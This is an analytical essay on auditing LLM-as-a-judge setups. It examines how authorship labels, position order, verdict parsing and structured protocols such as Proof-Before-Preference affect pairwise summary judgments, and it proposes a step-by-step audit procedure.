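If the labels have to stay, the experimenter can average the verdicts from the four labelled prompts, which cover both labellings in both orders. Let q be the texts' contribution to candidate 1's margin over candidate 2, m the contribution of the favored label and s the contribution of the first slot. If these contributions simply add up, the margins are:

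| Candidate 1's label | Candidate 1 first | Candidate 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| "LLM" | q + m + s | q + m − s |
| "Traditional ML" | q − m + s | q − m − s |

The average is q, since every m and s appears twice with a plus and twice with a minus. A change that occurs under both labellings doesn't cancel. For example, if labels make the judge declare fewer ties whichever way they are assigned, the average will contain fewer ties too.

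Averaging also can't recover how the judge would have ruled on the texts in pairs where it followed the label. Suppose candidate 1 is better in every pair, and the judge follows the label in 60% of pairs and the texts in the other 40%. Candidate 1 wins half of the label-driven verdicts and all of the text-driven ones, or 70% overall. The result no longer favors either label, but a judge that always followed the texts would have chosen candidate 1 in 100% of pairs.

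For 1,000 pairs, this takes 4,000 judge calls, compared with 2,000 for blind judging in both orders and 1,000 for a single verdict on each pair. Blind judging in both orders also cancels the slot effect and prevents the judge from following the label, so it is better whenever the labels can be left out.

Judging a pair more than once can produce contradictory verdicts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common rule for pairs judged in both orders, which is to accept the verdict if the two judgments agree and record a tie if they don't. Mahbub and Feng discard the contradictory pairs instead. That leaves each judge with a different set of pairs, probably the easier ones, so the judges' accuracies are harder to compare.

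Judges can often contradict themselves when the two texts swap places. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found contradictions in 25.3% of 1,120 pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. If the experimenter records them all as ties, a strong slot preference can look like a careful judgment that the texts are equal. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 comparisons of summaries in which Claude-Haiku-4.5's verdict depended on the order. The judge picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. Experimenters should therefore count ties the judge declared separately from ties that came from contradictions.

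The number of contradictions also depends on how software reads the verdict. Some evaluation programs don't let the judge write an answer and instead take whichever verdict has the higher probability as the first word. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared this method with reading the verdict from the full answer, using 924 pairs where the judge did not commit to a verdict at the start of its answer. Swapping the order reversed 89.7% of the verdicts read from the first word and 47.5% of those read from the full answer. The choice of method changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so an experimenter who checked only accuracy could miss the problem.

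### Criterion-guided judging

Tapwal and colleagues tried two remedies that leave the labels in the prompt and change how the judge reaches its verdict. In the first, which they call structured chain-of-thought, the judge scores each summary for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The weighted sum of a summary's scores determines its rank:

total for a summary = Σ (weight of criterion × score on criterion)

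The paper describes that method, but the printed prompt doesn't require scores. It lists the four criteria, then requires a verdict on which summary is better overall, followed by an explanation of two to four sentences. If the judges received this prompt and followed the format, they wrote no reasoning before the verdict, and the experiment tested the effect of naming the four criteria.

The table shows the results for 1,000 same-model pairs per judge. "Wins for 1" are verdicts of "1 beats 2".

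| Judge | Ties: blind | Ties: original | Ties: flipped | Wins for 1: blind | Wins for 1: original | Wins for 1: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 840 | 215 | 210 | 97 | 680 | 683 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 804 | 198 | 200 | 110 | 660 | 645 |
| Mistral-7B | 710 | 76 | 71 | 206 | 920 | 898 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 728 | 103 | 97 | 168 | 867 | 861 |
| Zephyr-7B | 735 | 128 | 123 | 142 | 805 | 820 |

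Without labels, the judges mostly declared ties, in agreement with the human annotators. With labels, each judge declared more than 600 fewer ties per 1,000 comparisons, and verdicts for "1" rose by nearly as much. Placebo badges had a similar effect on ties, leaving between 95 and 240, but with them Qwen chose "2" in 770 comparisons.

Flipping the labels barely changed the counts. Gemma returned "1 beats 2" 680 times under one labelling and 683 times under the other. Again, it is unclear whether "1" refers to a candidate or a label. If it refers to a candidate, the effect of the label's meaning on wins is at most 0.011 for any judge, but if it refers to a label, the judges followed the label both times.

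The largest shift towards "1" under the criterion-guided protocol was 0.714, for Mistral, compared with 0.450 under the direct protocol. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that naming criteria makes judges more susceptible to labels. But a direct judge that starts with an even split and no ties can shift by only about 0.5, while a judge that starts with mostly ties can shift much further. If each tie counts as half a win for each candidate, as in many rankings, the criterion-guided shift is smaller than the direct one for four of the five judges. It falls from 0.46 to 0.27 for Gemma, from 0.39 to 0.25 for Llama, from 0.45 to 0.40 for Mistral and from 0.49 to 0.36 for Zephyr. Only Qwen's rises, from 0.29 to 0.39.

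The criteria didn't clearly make the judges more biased, but they didn't solve the problem. After flipped labels were corrected, the judges still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts. The high number of blind ties is puzzling, because the direct prompt also offered a tie and produced none. One added instruction seems unlikely to explain that difference, so the actual prompts or software may have differed in ways the paper doesn't describe.

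Having the judge reason before giving its verdict doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced it in some cases but increased it for the Qwen models.

### Proof before preference

The second remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, separates the collection of evidence from the verdict:

1. The judge writes a short note on each summary for each of the four criteria and quotes the passages that support it. It gives no scores or verdict yet.
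2. The notes are locked, so the judge can't edit them or add evidence.
3. Using only these notes, the judge gives each summary a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
4. The scores are added up, normally with equal weights, and the totals determine the verdict. A one-sentence explanation must refer to the notes.

Requiring the judge to quote passages before it gives a score is meant to stop it from choosing a winner first and finding reasons afterwards. Anyone can also check whether a quoted passage appears in the document or the summary, though a real quotation may still have had no influence on the score.

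With this protocol, the labels hardly changed the totals. Gemma returned 937 ties in the blind condition, 925 with the original labels and 923 with the flipped ones. It chose "1" as the winner 34, 39 and 39 times, respectively. Across all five judges and all three kinds of label, no published shift exceeds 0.010. The judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts after a correction, compared with 76% to 85% under the direct protocol.

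The revision rates are low, but they should be zero if the scores depend only on notes that the judge can no longer edit. Either the judges wrote new notes after the labels were corrected, or their scores didn't follow from the old ones. Gemma revised 22% of its verdicts, or about 220 in 1,000, but it had picked a winner in only 77 cases under the flipped labels, so at least 143 of the revisions must have turned a tie into a win. When Gemma saw the original labels from the start, it picked a winner in only 75 cases, so the correction itself seems to have made it pick winners more often.

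The printed prompt also shows the labels beside the summaries while the judge writes its notes, so a label could influence which passages the judge quotes. Locking the notes would then preserve the bias. The prompt puts the notes, scores and verdict into one set of instructions, and its output format has no place for the notes. A safer version would hide the labels in the first step and give the judge only the finished notes in the second.

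According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a related method called RULERS instead locks the criteria into a fixed, versioned set, requires evidence for every score and then calibrates the scores against human ratings. Calibration adds a check that Proof-Before-Preference lacks, because a judge that gave every text the same score could not be calibrated to match human ratings that differ.

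### Would the judge notice a better summary?

A judge that always answers "tie" would pass all of these tests and still be useless. It would detect every equal pair, never change its verdict because of a label, and never revise a verdict. Proof-Before-Preference returned ties in 824 to 937 of 1,000 blind comparisons, so its judges came close to this behavior on these pairs.

The ties may well be correct, and forcing a choice has its own drawback. Yagubyan found that judges confidently declared winners between answers whose separate scores were statistically indistinguishable. The remaining question is what the judge does when one summary really is better.

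Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure the two abilities separately. Invariance, S, is the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't affect it. Sensitivity, R, is the probability that it changes after an edit that should:

S = Pr(verdict unchanged | irrelevant edit)

R = Pr(verdict changed | relevant edit)

A judge that always gives the same answer has S = 1 and R = 0. Chen and colleagues prove that neither S nor R limits the other, so a high S provides no information about R.

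Chen and colleagues found this in practice when they asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. They used human annotators to establish which edits should change the answer, such as one that turns a claim that a method may work in one river basin into a claim that it works in all of them. When they set the judges' cutoffs so that S was at least 0.90, S averaged 0.945 but R only 0.319, meaning the judges ignored almost all of the irrelevant edits but also missed about two-thirds of the relevant ones. Judging summaries is a different task, so these figures can't be applied to Proof-Before-Preference, but they show why its sensitivity needs testing.

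Tapwal and colleagues published no such test. They compared LLM summaries with those of older programs, which differ greatly in quality, but they don't say which protocol they used. The comparison contains no ties, which suggests the direct one. Under Proof-Before-Preference, the judges picked a winner in 63 to 181 of 1,000 blind comparisons, but nobody checked whether the winners were better. The wins were split almost evenly between the candidates, as we would expect whether the judges were responding to real differences or guessing.

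The scoring system could also produce ties without making the judge less susceptible to labels. If the judge uses whole numbers and gives most summaries a 4 on each of the four criteria, two similar summaries will often both total 16. A label that made one summary seem slightly better would change its score only if it turned a 4 into a 5. A small but real improvement could also leave the score unchanged.

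An experimenter could test whether the judge still distinguishes the texts by damaging one summary in each pair, for example by swapping a profit and a loss, and then running the same protocol. If the judge still declares a tie on 90% of the original pairs but picks the undamaged summary in 90% of the altered ones, the remedy has worked. If it also declares a tie on most of the altered pairs, it has resisted the labels because it hardly distinguishes the texts.

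The experimenter can also compare protocols fairly by adapting a method from Chen and colleagues, who collect scores first and set the cutoff afterwards. The experimenter could count two totals as tied when they differ by up to one, two or three points, instead of only when they are equal, and do the same with scores from a simpler prompt. If the evidence notes help, Proof-Before-Preference should show smaller label effects than the simpler prompt at cutoffs where both detect the same share of damaged summaries.

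### A procedure for auditing a judge

An audit needs to measure label effects and sensitivity under exactly the same protocol:

1. Prepare 200 pairs of summaries, with one model writing both summaries in each pair. Make a second set by damaging one summary in each pair, and have people confirm that the damaged version is worse. Replace facts as well as deleting them, because a judge that simply prefers longer texts will detect every deletion.
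2. Run every pair blind in both orders, and do this twice to measure how often verdicts change by chance. Then run it with the authorship labels under both labellings and in both orders. Do the same with a pair of placebo badges. This takes 12 calls per pair, or 4,800 for both sets.
3. For each call, save the position and label of each text, the judge's full answer and the verdict that the software recorded. Mark answers that the software couldn't read, and don't assign them a default winner.
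4. On the undamaged pairs, calculate the share of ties in each condition, the label-meaning effect, the label-presence effect and the slot effect. Count individual reversals too, and compare them with the reversals between the two blind runs. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole pairs.
5. On the damaged pairs, calculate how often the judge picks the better summary when blind, when the label favors that summary and when the label favors the damaged one. Count ties as misses.
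6. Where the label reversed a verdict, compare the two rationales. Record whether they mention the label and whether the judge credits different summaries with the same quality.

Steps 3 and 5 are easy to skip, but the other results are hard to interpret without them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats unreadable answers and the software's fallback behavior as part of a judge's reliability, along with its accuracy and biases.

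The open-source library in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) can help auditors test a judge by changing a text's formatting, wording or length, or by reversing which answer counts as correct. In trials with four judges and four benchmarks, no judge was reliable on every benchmark. Auditors should therefore test a judge on the kind of text it will evaluate in practice, and repeat the test when the judge or its prompt changes.
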